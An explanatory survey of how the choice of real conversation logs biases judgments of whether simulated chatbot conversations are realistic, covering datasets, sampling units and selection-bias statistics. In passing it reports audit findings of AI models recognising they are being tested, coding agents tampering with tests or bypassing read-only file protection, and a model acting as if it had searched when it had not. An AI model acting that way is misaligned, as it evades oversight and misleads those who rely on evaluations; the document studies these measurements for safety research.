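# Selection bias in the real conversation data used to judge whether simulated AI conversations are realistic

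## Why real conversations are used to judge simulated ones

People who build or study chatbots need to know how a system behaves over a whole conversation, preferably before many people have used it. Paying testers to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the user. They learn little from this if the simulated user behaves unlike a person, so they usually compare the simulated conversations with real ones to check.

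The *realism baseline* is the set of real conversations that simulated ones are compared with. A *realism claim* is a statement that simulated conversations resemble real ones in a stated respect and for stated users. The real conversations always come from particular people reached in a particular way, so a realism claim can fail because of who those people were, even if the researchers compared the conversations carefully.

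### Models that play the user

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) treats red-teaming as a special case of searching for inputs that bring out a given behaviour. It lists several names for the models that do the searching, such as "autousers" and "investigator agents". In the multi-turn version, the simulated user writes each new message in response to the last reply, so pressure can build up as it might with a persistent person.

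Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), tests AI models in simulated conversations. An *auditor* model receives a short instruction, for example to play someone near the start of a manic episode and see whether the *target*, the model being tested, goes along with their plans. The auditor writes the user's messages and makes up the output of any tool the target tries to use, such as a file search. The target receives only what the auditor sends. A *judge* model then scores the finished transcript. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers include findings from these audits in the safety documents that accompany new models.

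Unrealistic simulated users can make tasks too easy for the model being tested. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having 451 people and 31 simulated users bring 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, to the same model. The model completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote short messages in 1.0% and was polite in 49.0%. Early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, also had unrealistic simulated users, who wrote faultless multi-paragraph messages and thanked the chatbot profusely.

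In safety tests, the target model may also recognise that the conversation is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite audits in which some models voiced this suspicion 17–21% of the time. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, passing is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

### Comparing features and asking a judge

One way to test realism is to compare whole collections of conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a framework for this with eight "dimensions". Two concern what users do in each turn: their intent (what they ask for) and their feedback (whether they praise, complain or ask for another try). Three concern the users themselves: the emotion they express, the personal details they disclose and the knowledge they seem to have. The last three are the text's length, its readability and vocabulary,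 and its grammatical errors.

For each real conversation, a language model first summarises the user's task. A simulated user then takes the same task to a chatbot, so every real conversation gets a simulated partner. After labelling both sets, Liu and colleagues compute a distance between them. For labels such as feedback they use total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets' shares in each category:

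TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

A score of 45% means that 45 of every 100 simulated turns would need a different label to match the real proportions. GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, scored 45.4% on feedback. UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, scored 6.7%. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102.

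Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took a similar approach to 24 simulators, using 5,000 real conversations for each of two tasks, coding and writing. A language model described how each user behaved, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Comparing how common each cluster is among real and simulated users distinguishes between missing behaviour that real users show and producing behaviour that they rarely show. For a baseline, the researchers matched each real conversation with a similar one by a different real user and found a divergence of 0.028 on coding, where zero means identical distributions. The closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246.

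The other way is to have a judge compare real and simulated transcripts in pairs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, pair a simulated transcript with each of a set of real ones. They tell the judge, a language model, that one of the two comes from a test, and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript. If the judge can only guess, the rate should be near 50%. Standard Petri audits designed to tempt a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) to tamper with tests had a win rate of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

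A judge can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but a single score does not identify them. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of test on simulated shoppers and add a third, which checks whether they become as frustrated with a deliberately bad shopping assistant as real shoppers did. They also found that language models without special training are often poor judges, so a high win rate may mean that the transcript is lifelike or that the judge is weak.

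### What the tests inherit from the real set

Real conversations for these tests come mainly from three sources. A *public log* is a released dataset of conversations, such as WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Production traffic* is the conversations people have with a deployed product, which the company running the product keeps. An *aggregate analysis*, such as a report from Anthropic's Clio system, describes patterns across many private conversations without releasing them.

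None of these is a random sample of everyone who uses a chatbot, so they can have *selection bias*, which is error that arises because the chance of entering a dataset depends on the thing being measured. Suppose a city surveys people at bus stops to find out how often its residents take the bus. The survey will over-represent daily riders and miss people who never ride, so the average will be far too high. Interviewing ten times as many people at the same stops would not fix this. Similarly, if users mostly share links to conversations that went well, a collection of shared conversations will understate how often conversations go badly.

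Whether a baseline is biased depends on the *target population*, meaning the conversations a claim is about, such as all chats with one product in one month. Liu and colleagues drew their 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept only English conversations, used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, and selected by hand conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. This gave them 50 to 95 conversations in each of 16 domains. The figure of 150 words per conversation is an average over the mix they chose, and a different mix could well give a different figure. The toxicity filter is a particular problem for judging red-teaming, because it removes many of the real conversations that would be most useful for comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not represent current users and encourage others to substitute their own.

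Mehri and colleagues' baseline, which compares real conversations with other real conversations, has the same limit. Both halves come from WildChat, so 0.028 measures how much WildChat users differ from one another, not how much they differ from users of other products.

The same simulation can seem more or less realistic depending on which real people it is compared with. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared one set of simulated customers with different groups of human customers. They measured the gap between a shopping agent's success rates with simulated and human customers at six levels of difficulty, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

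Win rates also depend on which real conversations the judge uses for comparison. Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor re-create 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, neither of their two methods for improving realism reached a 20% win rate when the judge compared each re-creation with the original session for the same task. When the judge compared the same re-creations with all 50 originals, one of the methods scored 33.1%. Kissane and colleagues had a judge compare real transcripts with other real transcripts, and the harmful WildChat conversations regularly lost even though they were real. They call their measure "highly dependent on the deployment data that we use", and their two real sets contained only 25 and 30 transcripts.

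### Thirty coding sessions

A study of coding agents shows how much can depend on a small baseline. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether coding agents take actions their users never asked for, without access to private traffic. Each audit starts from a real session between a developer and a coding agent. A language model chooses where to cut the session, and an auditor then plays the user for at most three exchanges. The auditor steers towards a chosen situation, such as one where the agent needs to edit a read-only file. The target model continues the work with everything before the cut as its history. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of three situations, three target models and 100 sessions.

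To check realism, Lim and Neo set aside 30 other real sessions, 20 benign and 10 in which the agent had misbehaved. They included the misbehaving sessions so that a judge could not identify the audits by misbehaviour alone. The judge compared 90 of the audits, all built from the same 10 original sessions, with each of the 30. These audits had a win rate of 0.42. The original sessions, compared with the same 30, had a win rate of 0.43, and audits that the auditor had invented from scratch had a win rate of 0.29.

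The comparison with the original sessions is the strongest part of the design, because anything unusual about the 30 sessions affects both figures. The difference between the two figures was −0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to +0.015. This is decent evidence that a few simulated exchanges made these sessions little or no easier for this judge to identify.

How well the 30 comparison sessions represent other users depends on who produced them. The sessions come from SWE-Chat, a public dataset of 5,851 coding-agent sessions from 205 public GitHub repositories, recorded with a command-line tool from Entire.io. Lim and Neo kept English-language sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code in which the agent had written all the code. About 31% of the sessions in their filtered pool belong to one repository, entireio/cli, which, judging by its name, holds the recording tool's own code. They capped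 the number of sessions per repository when choosing their 100 starting points but sampled the 30 comparison sessions uniformly, so perhaps nine come from that repository.

The win rate therefore applies to English-speaking developers who work in public, let Claude Code write everything and have installed a tool that records them. It isn't evidence about engineers working on a company's private code, or about someone who asks a chatbot in Portuguese about a rash. Lim and Neo suggest that a larger set might give a more accurate estimate. More sessions from SWE-Chat would reduce the uncertainty about its own users, but they still wouldn't cover these other groups. That uncertainty is considerable, since 92% of the variance in the audits' win rates was between sessions and 0.3% was between target models.

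The win rate also depends on the split between 20 benign and 10 misbehaving sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit beats benign sessions 35% of the time and misbehaving ones 55% of the time. Its win rate against the 30 is (20 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.55) / 30, or 0.42. Against 27 benign and 3 misbehaving sessions, the same audit would score 0.37. Lim and Neo sensibly chose their proportion to suit audits that aim at misbehaviour, but it is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave. Comparing 0.42 with the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported would not show that continuing real sessions is the better method, because the judges differed and the real set behind the 32.8% was 25 sessions of the first author's own.

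### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of realistic simulation often fail to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that a transcript looks real, meaning that a judge who sees it beside a real one cannot tell which is which. The continuation audits support a claim of this kind. For this comparison, the baseline has to contain real transcripts of the same type as the simulated one.

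Saying that a set of transcripts has a realistic mix is a stronger claim than saying that each transcript is realistic. A thousand simulated conversations could each pass for real even if every user is patient, fluent and asking about Python. Comparing the distributions of simulated and real conversations can reveal this, as long as the real conversations have the same proportions as the target population.

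For safety the claim that usually counts is that a failure rate matches deployment: if a model misbehaves in 2% of simulated conversations, it will misbehave in about 2% of real ones. That does not follow from a transcript looking real. In Lim and Neo's read-only scenario, the target models got round the file's protection in 87 to 94 of every 100 audits, yet the auditor had instructions to set up a locked file every time. The rate in ordinary use is a sum over situations:

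failure rate = Σ (share of conversations in a situation × failure rate in that situation)

If one session in a thousand involved a locked file and models bypassed the lock in 90% of those sessions, this kind of failure would occur in 0.09% of all sessions. The audits estimate the bypass rate but contain no information about how often sessions involve a locked file.

Making simulations more realistic does not reliably bring their failure rates closer to the true rates. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated user's instructions using what they had learned about people. Some of the simulated user's features became closer to those of real people, but on the 50 tasks they tried, the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Kissane and colleagues achieved a large gain in win rate, but how often the target tampered with tests did not change significantly. When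 Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic, three target models behaved more worryingly and a fourth, GPT-5.5, behaved less worryingly.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate the failure rate more directly. They take de-identified conversations from an earlier model's deployment, keep the opening fixed and have the new model write the next reply. Situations therefore appear in the same proportions as they did among the earlier model's users. This method requires production traffic, which OpenAI has and most researchers do not. The nearest substitute is a public log, but OpenAI has cautioned that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current private traffic, or may reveal them at different rates.

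## Choosing the target population and the unit of sampling

Whether a public log can represent production traffic depends on which traffic a claim is about. "Real users" is too vague, because it includes a student asking ChatGPT about an essay, a programmer directing a coding agent and a customer typing into an airline's support window. Before choosing a realism baseline, a researcher has to decide whose conversations the claim covers, with which product and in which period. The researcher also has to choose the *sampling unit* to draw at random, which can be a user, a conversation or a single turn (one user message and the reply to it).

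### Whose conversations, with what and when

The OpenAI study that replays old conversations with a new model gives a good example of a fully specified population. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic through the API and the Codex coding agent, and any conversation with an attached file. This left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and they describe their rates as most representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic". The rates therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT misbehaves in conversations outside that population, such as those where someone uploads a spreadsheet.

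Researchers outside the companies can be equally specific about their target population. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. They recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people to do small online tasks, and two thirds of the participants were men. They write that their results describe active, digitally literate ChatGPT users whom Clickworker can reach, not the populations of the four countries. The sample leaves out people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

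The period sampled can matter as much as the product. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed new users of the English-language version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed their habits very little, and Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of the shift to newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. A baseline from April would have misrepresented how people used the same product in September. Williams and colleagues likewise found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

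Cleaning a dataset also changes the population it represents. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) kept only LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations of 2 to 50 turns with no empty messages. The length limit removed just 1,540 of a million conversations. This hardly matters for a study of typical users, but it would remove all the evidence for a study of how models behave late in very long conversations.

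### How self-selection shifts an average

Once the population is fixed, simple algebra gives the error from a self-selected log. Suppose the population has N conversations and the aim is to estimate the share that are "boundary-testing" chats, in which the user tries to find out what the model will refuse. For conversation j, let Yⱼ be 1 if it is a boundary-testing chat and 0 if not, and let pⱼ be its chance of entering the log.

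The true share is the population mean of Y. The log should contain about Σpⱼ conversations, of which about ΣpⱼYⱼ are boundary-testing chats. So the share in a large log will be close to

log mean = ΣpⱼYⱼ / Σpⱼ

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns both sums into population averages:

log mean = mean(pY) / mean(p)

Subtracting the true share, mean(Y), and putting everything over the same denominator gives

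bias = [mean(pY) − mean(p) × mean(Y)] / mean(p)

The part in square brackets is the definition of the covariance between p and Y, so

bias = Cov(p, Y) / mean(p)

The bias is the covariance between a conversation's chance of inclusion and the measured quantity, divided by the average chance of inclusion. It is zero if every conversation has the same chance of entering the log, or if the chances vary but are uncorrelated with the measured quantity. For example, a log that over-represents people with large monitors does not bias the estimated share of boundary-testing chats unless those people test boundaries more or less often than others.

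The bias therefore depends on both the log and the question it is used to answer. The same log could give an accurate share of conversations in French and a badly wrong share of boundary-testing chats, so readers learn little from a general claim that a log is "representative".

### A million conversations worth about three

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote this formula in a way that separates the quality of a dataset from its size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaces the chance of inclusion with a plain record of what happened: 1 if a conversation is in the log and 0 if it is not. The error of the log's average is then exactly

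error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the log, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the log and the measured quantity. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any dataset, however the data were collected.

Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 1 million of them end up in a public log. Suppose also that boundary-testing chats make up 2% of all conversations (20 million) but 10% of the log (100,000). The log then contains one in 200 boundary-testing chats, compared with about one in 1,090 of the others.

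The covariance formula gives the error directly. The average of pY is 100,000 divided by 1 billion, or 0.0001. The average of p is 0.001 and the average of Y is 0.02, so their product is 0.00002. The covariance is the difference between them, 0.00008, and dividing it by the average of p gives 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

In Meng's version, f is 0.001, so the middle term is √999, or about 31.6. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with a 2% share of yeses is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14. The correlation must therefore be 0.08 / (31.6 × 0.14), or about 0.018. That is several hundred times larger than the correlation in a random sample from a population of a billion, which would typically be around 0.00003, though most researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.018 as too small to matter.

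The typical error (the root of the average squared error) of a random sample of n conversations is σ / √n. This equals the log's error of 0.08 when n = (0.14 / 0.08)², or about 3. For this question, the log of a million conversations is therefore about as accurate as three conversations drawn at random. Most samples of three would contain no boundary-testing chats and give an estimate 2 points too low, while about 6 in 100 would contain at least one and give an estimate more than 30 points too high. A random sample of 1,000 would typically be off by 0.4 points.

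Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a preference and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate of Trump's share no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

The middle term of the identity shrinks as f grows, so a larger log reduces the error if ρ stays the same. But ρ usually changes when a log grows through the same channel. Suppose the log in the example grows to 10 million conversations because the same website attracts ten times as many of the same kinds of user. Boundary-testing chats are still 10% of the log, so the error is still 8 points. The middle term has fallen to about 9.9, but the correlation has risen to about 0.057, which offsets the fall. *Big data, big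 problems* (2021), a reply to an analysis of COVID-19 vaccination surveys, makes the related point that a rise in this correlation need not mean that the sampling mechanism has changed. In the example, the error can stay at 8 points until the log reaches 200 million conversations, when it contains every boundary-testing chat in the population.

A larger log only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 9.94% to 10.06% for the log of 1 million and 9.98% to 10.02% for the log of 10 million. Both intervals are far from the true figure of 2%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

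In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated the same effect with real conversations. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated their satisfaction with every reply they received from a language model, so the true averages are known. They repeatedly drew samples in which replies that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between selection and satisfaction was only 0.029 in size. As the samples grew, the bias persisted, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less often than 95% of the time. Adding an AI model's predicted rating for every reply, a common way to make such estimates more precise, does not remove the bias, because the corrections to those predictions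 come from the same skewed sample.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the log alone, because the log contains only conversations that were included. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when the result is known. For chatbots, this would require a trustworthy figure for the whole population, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that errors in either the survey or the benchmark will distort the estimate of ρ. Meng suggests taking plausible values from similar datasets and testing how much the conclusion changes. Reweighting a log also depends on this kind of outside information.

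The identity covers only errors in who or what enters the data. If a classifier mistakes horror fiction for boundary-testing, the share will be wrong even in a perfect random sample. *Big data, big problems* criticises the framework for leaving out such sources of error, and Meng himself limits it to cases where the recorded values can be trusted. A low ρ would therefore be a good sign about selection, but it would not show that the final figure is right.

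Kawano and colleagues recommend a *probability sample*, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This is the right choice for anyone with access to the full traffic. The chances do not have to be equal, because an analyst who knows them can correct for the differences.

### Users, conversations and turns

Even a perfect random sample can give very different answers depending on whether the researcher samples conversations or turns. Suppose 90 conversations have 2 turns each and 10 have 50 turns each. The long ones are 10% of the conversations but contain 500 of the 680 turns, about 74%. A researcher who samples conversations will therefore read mostly short ones, while one who samples turns will read mostly turns from long conversations.

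Suppose also that the 100 conversations come from 40 users, and that the model fails once in each of five long conversations, all with the same user. A failure could be giving dangerous advice after repeatedly refusing to give it. Each row of the table describes these same events.

| What the researcher draws | What the result means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Share of users who met a failure | 1 of 40, or 2.5% |
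| A conversation | Share of conversations with a failure | 5 of 100, or 5% |
| A turn, judging only its reply | Share of replies that were failures | 5 of 680, or 0.7% |
| A turn, judging its whole conversation | Share of turns that belong to a conversation with a failure | 250 of 680, or 37% |

All four figures are correct, but calling any of them "the failure rate" would mislead readers. The last is the easiest to produce by accident. It results when researchers draw turns at random, read the conversations those turns came from, and report the result as a share of conversations.

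In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the unit of sampling varied within one study. Clio starts from a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways.

One sampling strategy for Clio selected conversations directly, so short and long conversations had the same chance of selection. Clio received each transcript up to its most recent turn. Anthropic used this strategy for its breakdown of general usage, which covered 1 million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, and for a test of its safety classifiers.

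In the other strategy, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's individual replies. When several sampled replies came from one conversation, they kept only the latest and gave Clio the transcript up to that point. Long conversations were more likely to enter the sample because they contained more replies. They used this strategy to compare languages, using about 2.3 million conversations from 24 October to 13 November.

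Removing duplicates makes the second strategy's weighting depend on how densely the replies were sampled. In the example with 90 short conversations and 10 long ones, drawing one reply in 1,000 would make about 73% of the sampled conversations long, close to their share of turns. Drawing one reply in five would make about 24% long, because many long conversations would come up several times but count only once. Recovering the shares of conversations from such a sample would require knowing both the sampling rate and the conversation lengths.

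The two strategies also suit different uses as a baseline. The finding that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of Claude.ai conversations counts each conversation once, so a set of simulated conversations could aim to match that share directly. The language comparison gives extra weight to topics that people discuss at length. It can also miss late failures, because Clio receives nothing after the sampled reply. If that reply is the twelfth of 50, Clio doesn't receive a failure in the fortieth.

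Choosing users as the unit raises a different problem, since a few people account for much of the traffic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants averaged 162 conversations each, but the median was 60. A quarter had 15 or fewer and a quarter had 193 or more. If an analyst counts every conversation equally, a person with 193 has about 13 times as much influence as a person with 15. Hicke and Tomlinson drew one sample by conversation, about 1,000 a day, and another by user. The user sample included about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, so that there would be enough heavy users to study. Heavy users sent more messages per conversation and brought more complex, professional tasks. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times larger than the changes in individual users over time.

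Because people are consistent from one conversation to the next, many conversations from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have 202,590 conversations from only 1,252 people. A confidence interval that treats every conversation as independent will usually be too narrow, even if there is no selection bias.

The unit of sampling also needs a definition. Hicke and Tomlinson identified Copilot users by account logins and cookies, but WildChat does not provide accounts, so there they had to use scrambled IP addresses. Several people can share an address and one person can use several, so they treat their WildChat results about individual users with caution. The meaning of "conversation" can be just as unclear. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella define it as one ChatGPT session, or one page in the app, and a person could return to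 that page for weeks or open a new one for every question.

### Matching the unit to a claim about multi-turn failures

The conversation is the natural unit for a claim about how often a model gives in at some point during a conversation. Each conversation should have an equal chance of selection, and the judge should read it to the end. Clio's direct strategy fits this claim better than its sampling of replies.

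Estimating how many people a failure affects requires counting users over a fixed period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. The user figures are higher because one message is enough to count a person for the whole week, while all of that person's ordinary messages are included in the message total. A simulation that applied the 0.15% user rate to messages would therefore contain five times too many messages showing such attachment.

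Turns are the right unit for estimating how often the next reply will go wrong, given everything before it. Williams and colleagues measured this by drawing user turns uniformly and grading only the new model's one reply to each. Converting their rates into shares of conversations requires knowing how failures cluster. GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. If each reply carried that risk independently, about 1.7% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one case. If the cases were concentrated in a few conversations, the share would be lower. When Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute, they drew conversations instead of turns and regenerated only the last reply in each. Some of the difference between their private and public results could therefore come from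 the change of unit.

Some claims are about change across many conversations, such as the claim that users grow more dependent on a chatbot over several months. Testing them requires sampling users and collecting each user's complete history, which a sample of separate conversations cannot provide. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected such histories from 300 people recruited through Prolific, another site for paid research participants.

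The simulated conversations have to match the baseline in length as well as in unit of sampling. Suppose simulated users are perfectly realistic at every turn, and a model has a 1% chance of failing at each turn with either real or simulated users. About 18% of simulated conversations with 20 turns would contain a failure, compared with 2% of real conversations with 2 turns. This ninefold difference comes entirely from length. Reporting failure rates separately for short, medium and long conversations would avoid mistaking it for a lack of realism.

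Failures that appear only late in long conversations are hard to study because a random sample may contain very few long conversations. Deliberately sampling more of them is sensible, as long as the enlarged sample isn't used to estimate how common long conversations are. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-term conversations, addresses a similar problem with messages that a model can answer well only by remembering earlier ones. It drew 1,227 user turns without regard to whether they required memory, then searched 11,581 unused messages and added 373 that did. The added messages provide enough cases to measure how well models handle memory, but the paper calculates every rate that describes ordinary traffic from the original 1,227 turns alone.

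## Who is in the public conversation logs

Researchers without access to a company's traffic mostly take real conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two collections of shared links, ShareGPT and ShareChat. Each contains whatever came through one website or one kind of link, so finding out who is in a log means tracing how they got there.

### WildChat

WildChat came from two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models and demonstrations. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to consent twice (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *WildChat*). The first screen described what data the researchers would collect and how they might use it. A pop-up then asked visitors to agree that their data "may be published or shared". Anyone who refused could not reach the chatbot, so the log contains nobody who turned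 down publication, and it does not show how many people left at that point.

The first full release covers 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The chatbots saved each turn separately, so Zhao and colleagues joined 2.7 million turns into conversations by matching earlier messages, IP addresses and browser details. They held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and released 1,039,785, although one passage of the paper gives the total as 1,009,245. About 59% of the conversations have a single turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

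WildChat counts each IP address as a user, for a total of 204,736. Of these, 21.6% were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia and 10.0% in China, followed by Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Germany. English accounts for 53% of turns, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%.

A later release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), extends the collection to the end of July 2025 and contains 4,743,336 conversations. Researchers have to apply for it and explain why they need toxic content, but a version without that content is open to everyone. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,199,860 conversations in the WildChat release it uses for comparison, which is probably the open version.

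The two WildChat releases differ in more than size. The first has about 5.1 conversations per user and 2.54 turns per conversation, while the one that Yan and colleagues describe has 1.7 and 1.61. Its average user message is almost seven times as long, at about 1,990 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 296. Removing toxic conversations may explain some of the difference, but a change this large suggests the users, or the material they pasted in, had changed too. Researchers who cite WildChat to support a claim about realism should therefore say which release they mean.

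### LMSYS-Chat-1M

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website that a group of mostly university researchers ran for people who wanted to try out language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that the million conversations date from April to August 2023 and came from 210,479 IP addresses. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. They could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or use Chatbot Arena, which showed replies from two unnamed models side by side and let the visitor pick the better one. The group kept people coming back by regularly publishing a leaderboard.

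The site offered 25 models, but 49% of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna was the default, so its share is weak evidence of what visitors preferred. Only 7,304 conversations are with GPT-4.

Each record names one model, so a transcript from a two-model chat apparently includes only one of the two replies the user saw. The user's next message may respond to the missing reply. A judge reading the transcript could then find a real user's behaviour strange.

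Scripts may have sent some of the messages. Zheng and colleagues sorted messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and found that two topics contained many messages written to the same template. They suspect scripts submitted these in batches, and they deliberately left such duplicates in the dataset.

### ShareGPT and ShareChat

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users could post a conversation and get a link to share. The version that Zhao and colleagues compared with WildChat has 94,145 conversations, and nobody knows how many users they came from.

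Chatbots now have their own share buttons, which create a public page for a conversation. Yan and colleagues built the ShareChat dataset from these pages. They searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for addresses in the format each company uses for shared chats. An automated browser then opened the pages and saved the text. ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025.

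ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of the conversations in ShareChat, or 72%. Perplexity accounts for 17,305, Grok for 14,415, Gemini for 7,402 and Claude for 946, which is less than 1%. A researcher who used ShareChat to judge whether simulated Claude conversations are realistic would therefore be comparing them with 946 real ones, spread over as much as two and a half years.

ShareChat contains only conversations that a user chose to share and whose links the Internet Archive had picked up. The Archive probably seldom picked up links that people sent privately to a friend. ShareChat's users agreed to make a page public, but unlike WildChat's users, they were not asked about joining a research dataset. Yan and colleagues had ethics approval for the collection and used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details.

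| Log | Conversations | Users | Turns per conversation | Share in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full release | 1,039,785 | 204,736 IP addresses | 2.54 | 53% of turns |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 IP addresses | 2.02 | 78% of turns |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | Unknown | 3.51 | 92% of turns |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Unknown | 4.62 | 62% of conversations |

### Why these people and not others

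Price is the most obvious reason to use WildChat's chatbots. GPT-4 on ChatGPT required a paid subscription in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues offered it for free. That this drew people in is an inference, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because only 24% of the conversations used GPT-4. The other 76% used GPT-3.5, which was free to anyone with a ChatGPT account. People who used GPT-3.5 through WildChat presumably didn't want an account or couldn't get one.

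The researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because they could not afford to run it. This gap offers a way to test whether free GPT-4 attracted a distinct group of people. If it did, the mix of topics and countries should have shifted when the chatbot disappeared and shifted back when it returned.

Many visitors could not open an ordinary ChatGPT account where they lived. OpenAI lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries where it does not operate. Russia and China alone account for 26% of WildChat's IP addresses. Nobody asked these visitors why they came, but the block is a very plausible reason. This matters a great deal if the target population is ChatGPT's production traffic, because about a quarter of WildChat's users were in places that should contribute almost nothing to it. The true share could be higher or lower, because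 people who route their connection through another country appear to be in that country.

The idea that the logs come mainly from technical people has weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests. Zheng and colleagues write that most of their users are "LLM hobbyists and researchers", which fits the site's purpose, but they don't report a survey. Zhao and colleagues infer that most WildChat users are "likely associated with the IT community" because the chatbots were on Hugging Face. Ai2, the institute that released WildChat, omits the "likely" on the dataset's website and says the service "predominantly attracts" developers and people connected to IT.

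WildChat's contents don't obviously fit that description. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening messages of 1,000 conversations. In their breakdown, which used English messages, 61.9% asked for help with creative or other writing and 6.7% were about coding. People who work in IT also write stories and emails, so this does not refute the claim. Zhao and colleagues also mention that links to the chatbots had spread through various subreddits (discussion groups on Reddit). These links could have brought in quite different people, but the paper does not estimate how many visitors came through them.

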